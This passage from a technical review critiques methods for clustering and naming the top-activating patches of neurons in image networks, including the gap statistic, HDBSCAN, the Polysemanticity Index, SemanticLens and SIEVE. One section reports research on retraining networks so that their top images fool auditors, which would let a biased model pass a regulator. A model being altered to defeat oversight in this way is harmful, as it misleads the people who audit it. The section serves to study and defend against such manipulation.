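| 2 | 4 | 16 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6 | 0.88 |

The gap is largest at two clusters, and the rule selects two. For the patches at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, an evenly spaced reference set is identical to the data, so every gap is 0, and the rule selects one cluster.

Choosing reference data for real embeddings is hard. Photographs occupy a small, irregular part of the embedding space, so points drawn uniformly from a box around them don't resemble embeddings of photographs. Compared with such points, nearly any collection of pictures will seem to have clusters. A better reference is a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the patch embeddings.

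Distance thresholds and HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions, can return a single cluster without using reference data. The next table compares the methods on the two sets of six patches.

| Method | 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest silhouette score | 2 clusters | 2 clusters |
| Gap statistic | 2 clusters | 1 cluster |
| Distance threshold | 2 clusters for thresholds from 1.5 to 8 | 2 clusters only for thresholds from about 2 to 3 |
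| HDBSCAN, minimum size 3 | 2 clusters | 1 cluster or none |

HDBSCAN never splits the evenly spaced patches into two large enough groups, because no gap between neighbours is wider than the rest. By default, the standard software then labels every patch an outlier, but it returns one cluster if the user turns on the setting that allows a single cluster.

Bağcı and colleagues use HDBSCAN to split neurons, and they show a neuron that it left whole because it found only one cluster. They cluster contribution vectors, so their counts do not describe how many kinds of picture a neuron responds to. But the counts show how much HDBSCAN's answer depends on its settings. In one layer of the same network, the average number of clusters per neuron changed as follows:

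| Top-activating patches per neuron | Minimum cluster size | Average clusters per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 3.96 |
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 400,000 | 750 | 11.41 |

Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to match the size of competing methods, so the averages are more a result of that choice than a measurement.

Another HDBSCAN setting controls the level of detail. Its successive splits form a tree, and the user can keep either the small groups at the tips or the groups that persist over the widest range of distances. Bağcı and colleagues keep the groups at the tips, which would give four clusters for the dogs and teapots if the minimum cluster size were two.

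The quality scores do not identify a best number of clusters either. With 60,000 patches per neuron, lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 100 produced more and smaller clusters. The similarity score of the new neurons fell from 63 to 58, but the score on the test with a single named concept rose from 29 to 36, so the two scores favor different cluster sizes.

### Whether the same clusters come back

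Another test is resampling, in which the researcher clusters many random subsets of the patches, each containing perhaps 80% of them, and checks whether pairs grouped together in one subset are also grouped together in the others that contain both. Real clusters should not depend on a few particular patches.

If we remove any two of the patches at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, k-means still puts the boundary between 2 and 8. The row from 0 to 5 is less stable. K-means divides the full row between 2 and 3, but without the patches at 0 and 1, it divides the rest between 3 and 4, which puts the patches at 2 and 3 in the same cluster.

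A high score on this test does not prove that a gap separates the clusters. If a few hundred patches form one long strip, k-means will cut it near the middle every time, and most pairs of patches will stay together or stay apart as before. The test also cannot compare two clusters with one, because a single cluster is always perfectly stable. If the top-activating set contains near copies from the same photograph, the researcher should leave out whole photographs at a time. Otherwise, a near copy of almost every omitted patch will remain in the subset.

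Bağcı and colleagues ran a different stability test, clustering the same data three times. They matched the clusters between runs, measured how similar the matched pairs were and subtracted a penalty when the number of clusters differed. The average score was 92 out of 100. HDBSCAN has no random starting point, and they attribute the variation between runs to small numerical differences in the graphics-card software.

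This test used the same data throughout, so it does not show whether the clusters would reappear with other patches. Bağcı and colleagues repeated their main experiment on three random samples of patches, and the average similarity score hardly changed. But an average over hundreds of neurons can stay the same even if the clusters of individual neurons change.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar's Polysemanticity Index combines three scores into one number for each channel in the last two stages of ResNet-50. They run k-means on the CLIP embeddings of the channel's top 50 patches, with two, three, four and five clusters, and keep the clustering with the highest silhouette. That silhouette is the geometric score. The other two scores measure how well the clusters match the images' class labels and how clearly a word or phrase fits each cluster.

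A raw score could be high by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare each one with a null distribution: the scores that the same measure gives on 20 sets of data without the structure in question. They then calculate

z = (score − average null score) / standard deviation of the null scores

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A score equal to the null average becomes 0.5, a score two standard deviations above it becomes 0.88, and scores far above it all become close to 1. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores, so a channel with all three scores at the null average gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

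Gupta and Kumar compare the multiplication to a logical AND, meaning that a channel should need all three kinds of evidence to get a high index, but the formula is more lenient. A channel with two scores near 1 and the third at chance level gets about 0.5, four times what it would get with all three at chance. A channel with three scores of 0.79 gets about the same index.

In one of the paper's examples, channel 1680 has a high index, and its top patches fall into two groups of similar size, one showing columns and other vertical structures and the other showing foliage and textured backgrounds. In another, nearly all the top patches of channel 1721 show dog faces, but they still form small clusters by pose and viewpoint. This channel's index is lower, mainly because the clusters are hard to tell apart in words. The silhouette doesn't capture this difference because it measures how far apart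 two groups are, not whether they show the same kind of thing.

For last-stage channels with a high index, the best number of clusters is almost always two or three. Gupta and Kumar take this as support for their assumption that polysemantic neurons usually split into a few discrete concepts. But their procedure can only return two to five clusters. The evenly spaced row also gets its highest silhouette at two clusters, so getting a small number is weak evidence of real groups.

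The ranking of channels depends heavily on the number of patches. Gupta and Kumar recomputed the index with fewer patches and measured the rank correlation between each new ranking and the one from 50 patches. This correlation is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was about 0.21 with 10 patches and only 0.42 with 40. The 40 most activating patches are all among the top 50, so the order of the channels changed considerably even though four fifths of the patches were the same. Gupta and Kumar call the rankings robust to reasonable changes in settings, but they concede that the rankings remain sensitive to the number of patches.

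### A null distribution that leaves the clusters intact

The calibration of the geometric score has a more basic problem. Gupta and Kumar create the null data by rotating the embeddings. According to their formula, they apply one random rotation to all 50 patches, recalculate the silhouette, and do this 20 times with different rotations.

Rotating all the embeddings together does not change the distance between any two of them, just as turning a map does not move its towns closer together. In symbols, for any rotation R and any two embeddings x and y:

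(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

Rotation preserves the dot products between embeddings. When the embeddings have length 1, cosine distance depends only on these products, and the silhouette depends only on the distances, so a clustering has the same silhouette before and after the rotation. K-means may find slightly different clusters because it starts from random centres, but otherwise all 20 null scores equal the real one. The difference between the score and the null average is then 0, and the calibrated score is 0.5 for every channel, whether its patches form two tight groups or none.

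The published results do not fit this procedure. Gupta and Kumar measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen null one. With the rotation they describe, the geometric score should have an AUROC of about 0.5, the same as guessing, but they report 1.000 for the last stage and 0.960 for the stage before it. They also write that rotations preserve distances and, elsewhere, that the rotations destroy the geometric structure, which cannot both be true of the same operation.

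Perhaps their program gives each patch its own rotation. That would destroy the clusters, but it would also point the patches in random directions, which are nearly at right angles to one another in 512 dimensions. Every patch would then be about equally far from every other, and no clustering would score much above 0. Almost any set of real photographs would score higher, even one showing only dog faces. An AUROC of 1.000 would therefore be unsurprising, and it would show that the score separates photographs from noise, not that it separates polysemantic neurons from monosemantic ones. The standard deviation of the 20 null scores would show which procedure the program uses, because it is practically 0 if all patches rotate together.

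Geometry adds little to the index under either procedure. The calibrated geometric score is near 0.5 for every channel if all patches rotate together, and probably near 1 for most of them if each patch rotates separately. Multiplying each channel's index by nearly the same number hardly changes the ranking, so it would depend mostly on labels and words.

A suitable null distribution has to remove the groups while keeping the overall spread of the patches. The researcher can do this by drawing new points from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same average and spread as the patches. Fifty patches are too few to show how 512 numbers vary together, so the researcher would first have to reduce the 512 dimensions to a few. Shuffling each coordinate among the patches is not enough, because it can leave the groups in place. In the one-dimensional example, shuffling 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and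 10 only reorders them, so both groups remain.

### Forcing every neuron into two clusters

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) always uses two clusters instead of estimating how many there are. SemanticLens embeds a neuron's top-activating patches with a large pretrained image model such as CLIP or DINOv2, then calculates two scores.

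*Clarity* is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of patch embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. Clarity can be computed without clustering, but one loose group of patches can have the same clarity as two tight groups.

*Polysemanticity* is meant to tell them apart. SemanticLens divides the patches into two clusters, adds up the embeddings in each and compares the directions of the two sums:

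polysemanticity = 1 − cosine similarity between the two sums

If both clusters show the same thing, the sums point in nearly the same direction and the score is close to 0. If the clusters have nothing in common, the score is close to 1.

Dreyer and colleagues compared their scores with human judgement, recruiting more than 218 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the study of polysemanticity, participants looked at a neuron's top 20 patches and said whether they showed one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. The researchers discarded participants who made too many errors on a detection question and kept 85 of 108 sets of answers. Across their studies, the scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. The polysemanticity score predicted the perceived number of themes better than either clarity or the increase in clarity after clustering,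 an alternative measure from earlier work.

These results support using the score as a rough sign that a neuron's patches have more than one theme, but not as a test for separate groups, because it measures how far apart the two halves are and ignores whether there is a gap between them. For example, four embeddings at angles of 0, 5, 45 and 50 degrees form two tight groups whose sums are 45 degrees apart, which gives a score of 0.29. Four embeddings at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees form no groups, but they get a higher score of 0.50 because the sums of their two halves are 60 degrees apart.

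Forcing two clusters causes a different problem when a neuron responds to many things. Suppose it responds to 2p things, each with the same number of patches, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5. This is a realistic value, since CLIP finds some likeness between most photographs. In Bağcı and colleagues' experiment, the top images of an ordinary neuron had an average similarity of 0.60. If k-means puts p things into each cluster, then

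similarity between the sums = 0.5p / (1 + 0.5(p − 1))

For a neuron that responds to two things, p is 1, the similarity is 0.5 and the polysemanticity score is 0.5. The score falls to 0.33 for four things and 0.17 for ten. It falls as the neuron responds to more things because each cluster becomes a mixture, and the averages of two mixtures resemble each other.

Something like this may have happened in Bağcı and colleagues' comparison of 12 methods, which included the network's original neurons and several kinds of sparse autoencoder. Features from one kind, JumpReLU, had top images that were less alike than those of the original neurons, with a clarity of 53 against 60. Three vision-language models that judged the top images ranked JumpReLU last of the 12 and the original neurons ninth. But JumpReLU's polysemanticity score was 20, against 23 for the original neurons, which makes its features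 look less polysemantic.

Dreyer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained four networks on photographs from 26 classes, once to name the class and once only to tell animals from objects. Clarity was higher in all four networks when they had to name the class, which suggests that their neurons responded to a narrower range of pictures. Polysemanticity also rose in three of the four, although narrower neurons should be less polysemantic. In ResNet-34, for example, clarity rose from 37 to 44 and polysemanticity from 85 to 92. Forced clustering may explain this. A network can tell animals from objects without separating hens from flamingos, so one neuron may respond to many animals. Both of its clusters then contain a mixture of animals, and their averages are similar. A neuron that responds to only two classes gives two clean clusters and a higher polysemanticity score.

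## What changes with other images and weaker activations

Clustering can only find groups of patches that are in the top-activating set. The contents of that set depend on which images are in the probing dataset and how far down the ranking the researcher goes. A neuron can therefore have prototypes that no clustering of its top patches would reveal.

### What 50 patches can miss

Suppose a neuron responds to two things, and the second makes up 2% of its strong responses. If the top-activating set were a random draw of n patches from those responses, the chance of missing the second thing completely would be

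chance of missing it = 0.98ⁿ

One patch is also too few to form a cluster, because O'Mahony and colleagues require five. The table gives both chances for four set sizes.

| Patches | Chance that none show the second thing | Chance that at least five do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | over 99.9% |

Ji and colleagues, Gupta and Kumar, and O'Mahony and colleagues use the first three sizes. It would take about 460 patches to have a 95% chance of getting five. Near copies make the odds worse, because 50 patches from only 20 photographs are closer to 20 draws than to 50.

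A real top-activating set over-represents whatever excites the neuron most, so it is not a random sample. Imagine 1,000 dog patches with an average activation of 10 and 1,000 teapot patches with an average of 8, where both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The 50 highest activations lie above about 11.6. About 5% of dog patches reach that level, but only one teapot patch in 7,500 does. The top 50 will usually contain no teapots, even though teapots make up half the patches. The top 1,000 would contain about 159 teapots.

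A larger set doesn't help if the probing dataset lacks the right images. Gupta and Kumar study a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but they search for patches in Tiny-ImageNet, which covers 200. If a neuron responds to something found only in the other 800 classes, the search cannot produce a prototype of it.

### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. BERT is an early language model from Google, and the version they used turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number in the last layer as a neuron and found the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

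The top Quora questions for neuron 221 are about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences describe historical events and begin with a date. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pull things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a single clear prototype, which would have differed depending on the collection.

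Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections, but they list only 25 sets for neurons in total, so this average probably comes from few neurons.

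They repeated the test with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers, and both people found a pattern in 82% of those sets. A consistent theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron detects that theme. BERT gives similar sentences nearby embeddings, so the sentences farthest along any direction often resemble one another. A tight cluster of patches may likewise reflect how the embedding space is laid out and have little to do with the neuron.

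The patterns changed between collections because each collection fills its own region of the embedding space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its embedding. Combining the collections would not have solved the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of collections, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, one collection would have supplied the whole combined top ten. Ranking each dataset separately and comparing the prototypes is safer.

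Some of their findings did hold across collections. They sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that would almost never happen by chance. They found these stable relationships by using the whole range of activations, not the top ten sentences.

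The illusion may affect some neurons less than others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word are more likely to behave consistently. The top examples for these neurons came from at least two parts of The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. This is weaker evidence than testing the neurons again on separate collections, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

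### Reruns on photographs

Neuron labels in image networks also depend on the dataset. Network Dissection, an early labelling method, uses photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. It labels each neuron with the object whose outlines best overlap the neuron's strongest activations. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compared the labels that two such datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, produced for 123 neurons, and found that 69 neurons got very different labels. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts, so few of the differences seem to come from polysemantic neurons for which each dataset brought out a different concept.

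Some labels may have changed only because the two datasets have different lists of names. Clustering doesn't need such a list, so the figure of 69 in 123 probably overstates how often the groups of pictures would change.

A label can even be right when the dataset has no example of the concept. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes a method that uses CLIP to match neurons to words. The method correctly labelled a bird neuron using CIFAR-100, which has no birds. CLIP can score how birdlike each image is, so images that only resemble birds still help identify the concept. A prototype made of patches from the same dataset would have shown only those lookalikes.

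Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how many images a reliable label needs. One of the scores they analyse is AUROC, here the probability that an image with the concept activates the neuron more than an image without it. With probability 1 − δ, the measured score is off by at most

error = √(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n))

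where n is the number of images and ρ is the share that show the concept. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.03 for a concept in 5% of images but 0.19 for a concept in 0.1% of them. An error of 0.19 is large when guessing already scores 0.5. Narrow concepts, which are often the most informative ones, need far more data.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to test how stable a neuron's label is. They draw 100 new datasets from the original by picking images at random, with repeats allowed, and label the neuron on each one. They then list the labels, most frequent first, until the list covers 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave steadier labels than CLIP-Dissect. The same test would work for prototypes, and it would be more demanding than resampling the patches because it changes which patches rank among the most activating. But a concept missing from the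 original images will be missing from every redraw. Yan and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that the list contains the right concept. Its proof treats the redraws as independent new samples and assumes that one concept fits clearly better than all others, which may not be true of a polysemantic neuron.

Testing labels on new images is a stronger check. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labelled 64 neurons using the SUN2012 scene dataset, then tested each label on pictures from Google Images. Half of the neurons activated on at least 80% of the pictures that matched their label. An earlier run with ADE20K had confirmed 19 neurons, but it used a different network, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The confirmed labels were incomplete. For example, a neuron labelled "snowy mountain" activated on 95%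 of pictures of snowy mountains and on 53% of other pictures.

### Below the top range

Network Dissection normally looks at only the highest 0.5% of a neuron's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the search to all activations above zero. Its method uses K-means to cluster the activation values, not the patches, into five ranges from weakest to strongest. For each range, the method marks where in each image the activation falls within that range, then looks for the combination of up to three concepts, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", that best matches the marked places.

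Patches of cats and cars can fall in the same activation range, and patches of cats can be spread over several ranges, so an activation range is not a prototype. To find prototypes throughout the ranking, a researcher would have to cluster the patches within each range.

In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, La Rosa and colleagues often found general concepts such as "building" or "sky" at lower activations and more specific objects at higher ones. One neuron responded to streets at every activation level, but the settings became more specific as the activation rose. Weaker activations often occurred in the area around the object that produced the strongest ones. For these neurons, the top patches give a narrow but fair impression. Another neuron, however, had unrelated labels in different activation ranges, including windmills, closets and amusement parks.

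La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic across the full range of activations. Earlier work that looked only at the highest activations found 31%. They warn that the judgement is subjective. A higher figure was also more likely because each neuron was judged on 15 concepts, three from each of five ranges, and more concepts make a mismatch more likely. The labels are also rough. In the strongest range, the overlap between label and activation averaged only 9% of their combined area.

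Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They switched off each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. Loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers.

| Images with the highest activations | Share of the effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last stage |
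|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 31% | 39% |
| 25,000 | 77% | 85% |

Each of the top 100 images contributes nearly eight times as much to the neuron's effect on the network as an average image, but together they account for only 1.5% of that effect. Prototypes drawn from them therefore leave out most of the situations in which the neuron influences the network.

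Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron with a weighted sum of up to ten concepts:

activation ≈ w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that the image shows the concept, taken from labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The method fits the weights to images from the whole range of activations. For neuron 136 in the last stage, the largest weights include 2.78 for snowmobiles, 2.60 for skis and 1.97 for sleds. The neuron's top images show snow and skiing, but many images with lower activations show dogs and similar animals. Clustering the top 100 would probably miss the animals. Some of those dogs may have been photographed in snow, so testing the neuron on pictures of dogs indoors would help show whether it has two roles.

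### Whether weak activations are noise

Ji and colleagues object to this approach because low activations may lead to ambiguous interpretations. They don't test the objection, but La Rosa and colleagues' results partly support it. In ResNet-18, 93% of the weakest ranges got vague labels such as "black or blue or grey", and the same few labels recurred across neurons. In untrained networks, where there is nothing for the search to find, every range got labels of this kind.

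The share of vague labels fell to 37% in the second-weakest range, 1% in the middle range, and zero in the two strongest. So activations are mostly uninformative near zero, but not in the middle range. DenseNet-161, where the neurons studied could also produce negative values, showed the same pattern around zero. Its labels were vague in 95% of cases in the range nearest zero, but in only 5% in the most negative range. Strongly negative activations may therefore be worth describing with their own prototypes, which selecting only the highest activations would leave out.

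Weak activations do affect the network's output. La Rosa and colleagues blanked out one range of activations at a time and counted how often the prediction changed. Blanking the weakest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and blanking the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%. This doesn't refute the objection, because blanking any activation changes what later layers receive, whether or not it represented something a person could name. The weakest range also probably contains far more activations, so each one matters less. The same caution applies to Oikarinen and Weng's table.

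Prediction on new images is a better test, since pure noise can't be predicted. Oikarinen and Weng used their weighted sums to predict activations on 10,000 images not used in the fitting. For ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 0.12 for Network Dissection's. Some of the advantage comes from using several concepts instead of one. They also replaced the real activations with the predictions and measured the change in the network's loss. The predictions scored only 7%, on a scale where 0% is the result of using the neuron's average activation for every image and 100% means no change in loss. Much of the neurons' behaviour is still unexplained, and we can't tell from these scores how much of it is noise.

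The evidence favours building prototypes from patches sampled across several activation ranges, excluding the range nearest zero. PRISM, a method for language models, already samples text across a band of high activation percentiles.

### Altered top examples

Someone can also deliberately alter a network so that its top-activating examples mislead. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, further. This replaced all the original top images of the channels in one layer, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. They describe a company that wants to release a biased model and has to show it to a regulator. The company could make the neurons' top images look fair while the model's decisions stayed biased.

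A follow-up by Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed both the real top images and the synthetic ones from feature visualization at the same time, so comparing the two does not protect against this manipulation. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reports altered synthetic images for ten of ResNet-50's output neurons, with accuracy falling by about one percentage point or less. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how changes to a language model's input text, without changes to the model, can manipulate the features researchers use to interpret it.

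An auditor who receives a network from its developer therefore can't rely on prototypes from the top patches alone. In the 2024 experiment on AlexNet, the channels' overall ranking of images changed relatively little even though the top images were completely different, so patches from lower in the ranking might have revealed what the channels still did. Oikarinen and Weng hope that descriptions of the whole range will be harder to manipulate, but they did not test this. An attacker who knew that auditors checked the lower ranks could try to alter those too.

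## Turning clusters into descriptions people can read

A clustering algorithm returns groups of embeddings, which people can't read directly. Researchers usually present a prototype as a grid of patches, a synthetic image, a word or a sentence, and each of these omits some information about the cluster.

A grid shows the real patches nearest the cluster's centre, but the reader has to work out what they share. If nine patches all show red apples on a tree, the cluster could stand for apples, red things, round things or fruit among leaves. The grid also makes the cluster look more uniform than it is, because the patches nearest the centre are the most typical.

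A plain grid doesn't show which part of each picture matters either. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model wrote a description of each feature from up to five top examples, then judged which new examples matched it. Adding heat maps of the network's attention typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2 in early results. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.)

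A synthetic image from feature visualization leaves out incidental background, but it also lacks the ordinary setting that helps people recognise things. It can drift away from its cluster too. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, started from a photocopier and got a yellow dog.

A word is easy to search for, count and compare across thousands of neurons. But a reader can't tell from "apple" whether the neuron responds to the colour, the outline or the hollow around the stem. A sentence can include such visual detail, but every added detail can be wrong. "Red apples hanging from a branch" is a bad description of a neuron that responds equally to green apples in a bowl. Sentences are also easy to read too much into. *LatentLens* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged how well text matched a region of an image. GPT-5 was less reliable with full sentences than with single words, and more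 often found connections that may not exist.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, question whether a description needs words. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell examples that activate it from examples that don't, even without being able to say how. By that standard, a good grid of patches is enough to describe a neuron. Searching a whole network still requires words, and most recent work tries to generate written descriptions automatically.

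### Naming a cluster with CLIP

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training gave matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. This makes it possible to name a cluster as follows:

1. Embed every patch in the cluster with the image encoder.
2. Embed every phrase on a list of candidates with the text encoder.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each patch and each phrase.
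4. Average each phrase's similarities over the cluster.
5. Keep the phrase or phrases with the highest average.

The table uses invented similarities to show why clustering first helps. The example neuron responds to apples and to sports, with an equal number of patches for each.

| Phrase | Apple patches | Sports patches | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| baseball field | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
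| something green | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.245 |

Without clustering, the winner is "something green", which is not the best phrase for either group. With clustering, each group gets its own name.

The averaging in step 4 has a simple geometric meaning. For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product, and

average of (patch · phrase) = (average patch) · phrase

Ranking phrases by average similarity is therefore the same as ranking them by their similarity to the cluster's average embedding. The spread of the patches around that average has no effect on the ranking, so a tight cluster and a scattered one get the same name if their averages point in the same direction.

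The procedure also names every cluster, even one made up of unrelated pictures, because it picks the closest phrase on the list, however poor the match. If the neuron responds to the hollow around an apple's stem and the list has no phrase for that, the answer will probably be "apple".

### From neuron to phrases in SIEVE

SIEVE, the method of Ji and colleagues, names clusters this way. Its first stage selects neurons worth describing, and its second clusters their patches and names each cluster with a phrase. The third generates pictures from each phrase and checks whether they activate the neuron.

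The first stage rests on a doubt about top-activating sets. Every neuron has 20 top images, even one that responds to nearly everything at about the same level, and a description of those 20 would suggest a preference that the neuron doesn't have. SIEVE therefore calculates

ratio = 99th percentile of the activations / median activation

and keeps neurons whose ratio is above 10. Suppose two neurons both have a 99th percentile of 3. If the first has a median of 0.2, its ratio is 15 and it stays. If the second has a median of 0.6, its ratio is 5 and SIEVE drops it.

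The ratio can also penalise very selective neurons. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 from each class, so the 99th percentile is roughly the activation of the 500th-ranked image. If a neuron responds strongly to one class and weakly to everything else, the 500th image ranks well below the 50 from that class, and the ratio may be low. The filter works best for neurons whose preferred images make up at least 1% of the dataset, or about ten classes. It also fails for neurons that output zero on more than half of the images, because the median is then zero.

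The exact threshold seems to matter little. Ji and colleagues tried five values from 4 to 12, and the average result on their generated-image test stayed between 85.6% and 86.3%.

In the second stage, SIEVE crops the neuron's 20 most activating images and extracts a feature vector from each crop. It groups the vectors by agglomerative clustering, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. CLIP then compares the crops in each cluster with a list of phrases, and SIEVE keeps the two phrases with the highest average similarity.

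The silhouette score can't select a single cluster, so every neuron gets at least two clusters and therefore at least four phrases, some of which may repeat. A neuron that responds only to dogs might get two phrases about coats and two about muzzles, so the number of phrases doesn't show how many different things a neuron detects. The clusters are also small. With 20 crops in four clusters, each name is based on about five crops.

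SIEVE's phrases are often more specific than those of other methods. For neuron 37 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, they include "short dense coat", while other methods give broad labels such as "dog". For neuron 361, SIEVE gives "bristles of various colors" instead of "brush". A more specific phrase may not be more accurate. "Short dense coat" is the better description only if the neuron also responds to short-haired animals other than dogs, or fails to respond to long-haired dogs.

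### One description for the whole neuron

Most earlier methods gave each neuron a single description. Network Dissection needed photographs with outlined objects. MILAN, which came later, is a small network trained to write a phrase about a neuron's top images. CLIP-Dissect removed the need for labelled images. Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models to write longer descriptions of the top images. MAIA gives a language model tools for looking at top images, editing them and generating new ones, so it can run its own experiments.

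A single description can mention two things, but these methods don't first separate the two groups of images. Ji and colleagues compared several of these methods with SIEVE on the final layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for one class and the right answer is known. They used CLIP to measure how similar each method's description was to the real class name.

| Method | Similarity to the class name |
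|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.719 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.760 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 3,000 common words | 0.787 |
| SIEVE, 3,000 common words | 0.791 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 1,200 Network Dissection labels | 0.794 |
| SIEVE, 1,200 Network Dissection labels | 0.785 |

SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect score almost the same, and which one scores higher depends on the word list. But this comparison is a poor test of clustering, because a neuron that represents one class has no unrelated groups to separate.

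One layer earlier, where neurons can be polysemantic, clustering has a clearer but still modest effect. With the full method, 86% of the pictures generated from SIEVE's phrases strongly activated the neuron, compared with 82% without clustering. Removing the selection stage, which leaves out neurons with no clear preference, had a larger effect, lowering the figure from 86% to 78%.

### Scoring clusters by their labels and names

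Gupta and Kumar's Polysemanticity Index supplements its geometric score with a label score and a word score, which are meant to show whether a neuron's clusters differ in meaning.

The label score compares the clusters with the class labels of the images, using normalized mutual information:

label score = 2 × I(labels, clusters) / (H(labels) + H(clusters))

H is entropy, the uncertainty about which label or cluster a randomly chosen patch has. I is mutual information, how much knowing a patch's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label. The table gives the score for eight patches in two clusters of four.

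| First cluster | Second cluster | Label score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cats | 4 cars | 1 |
| 3 cats, 1 car | 1 cat, 3 cars | 0.19 |
| 2 cats, 2 cars | 2 cats, 2 cars | 0 |
| 4 patches from 4 classes | 4 patches from 4 other classes | 0.5 |

The last row shows why the score needs calibration. When every patch has a different label, any equal split, even a random one, scores 0.5. Gupta and Kumar build their null distribution by shuffling the patches' cluster assignments. In this example, every shuffle also scores 0.5, so the calibrated score correctly indicates chance level.

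But the calibrated score can fail to reflect a real division. If the first cluster held four breeds of dog and the second four kinds of vehicle, the score would be the same as for a random split, because the formula treats all labels as equally different. A neuron that responds to cat faces and cat legs scores even lower, at 0, because all its patches have the label "cat". But a dog neuron whose clusters happen to separate two breeds scores 1.

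The word score is meant to pick up distinctions that labels miss, such as the one between faces and legs. For each cluster, Gupta and Kumar compare the average CLIP embedding with a list of phrases and subtract the second-best similarity from the best:

gap = similarity of the best phrase − similarity of the second-best phrase

The word score is the gap between the scores of the two best phrases, averaged over the neuron's clusters. The idea is that a clear cluster has one phrase that fits much better than any other. But the gap also depends on which phrases are in the list. Suppose a cluster contains only dog faces, and its best phrases are "dog face" at 0.31 and "cat face" at 0.24, a gap of 0.07. If "face of a dog" is added to the list and scores 0.305, the gap shrinks to 0.005, although the patches haven't changed. A muddled cluster whose best phrases are "foliage" at 0.22 and "brick wall"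 at 0.20 now has a gap four times as large.

Gupta and Kumar's own list seems to have this problem throughout. They put each of 267 concepts (200 class names and 67 general concepts) into six sentence templates, which gives 1,602 phrases. Unless the program merges the six wordings of each concept before comparing, the two best phrases will often be the same concept in two templates, and the gap between them will mostly measure the template's effect on CLIP.

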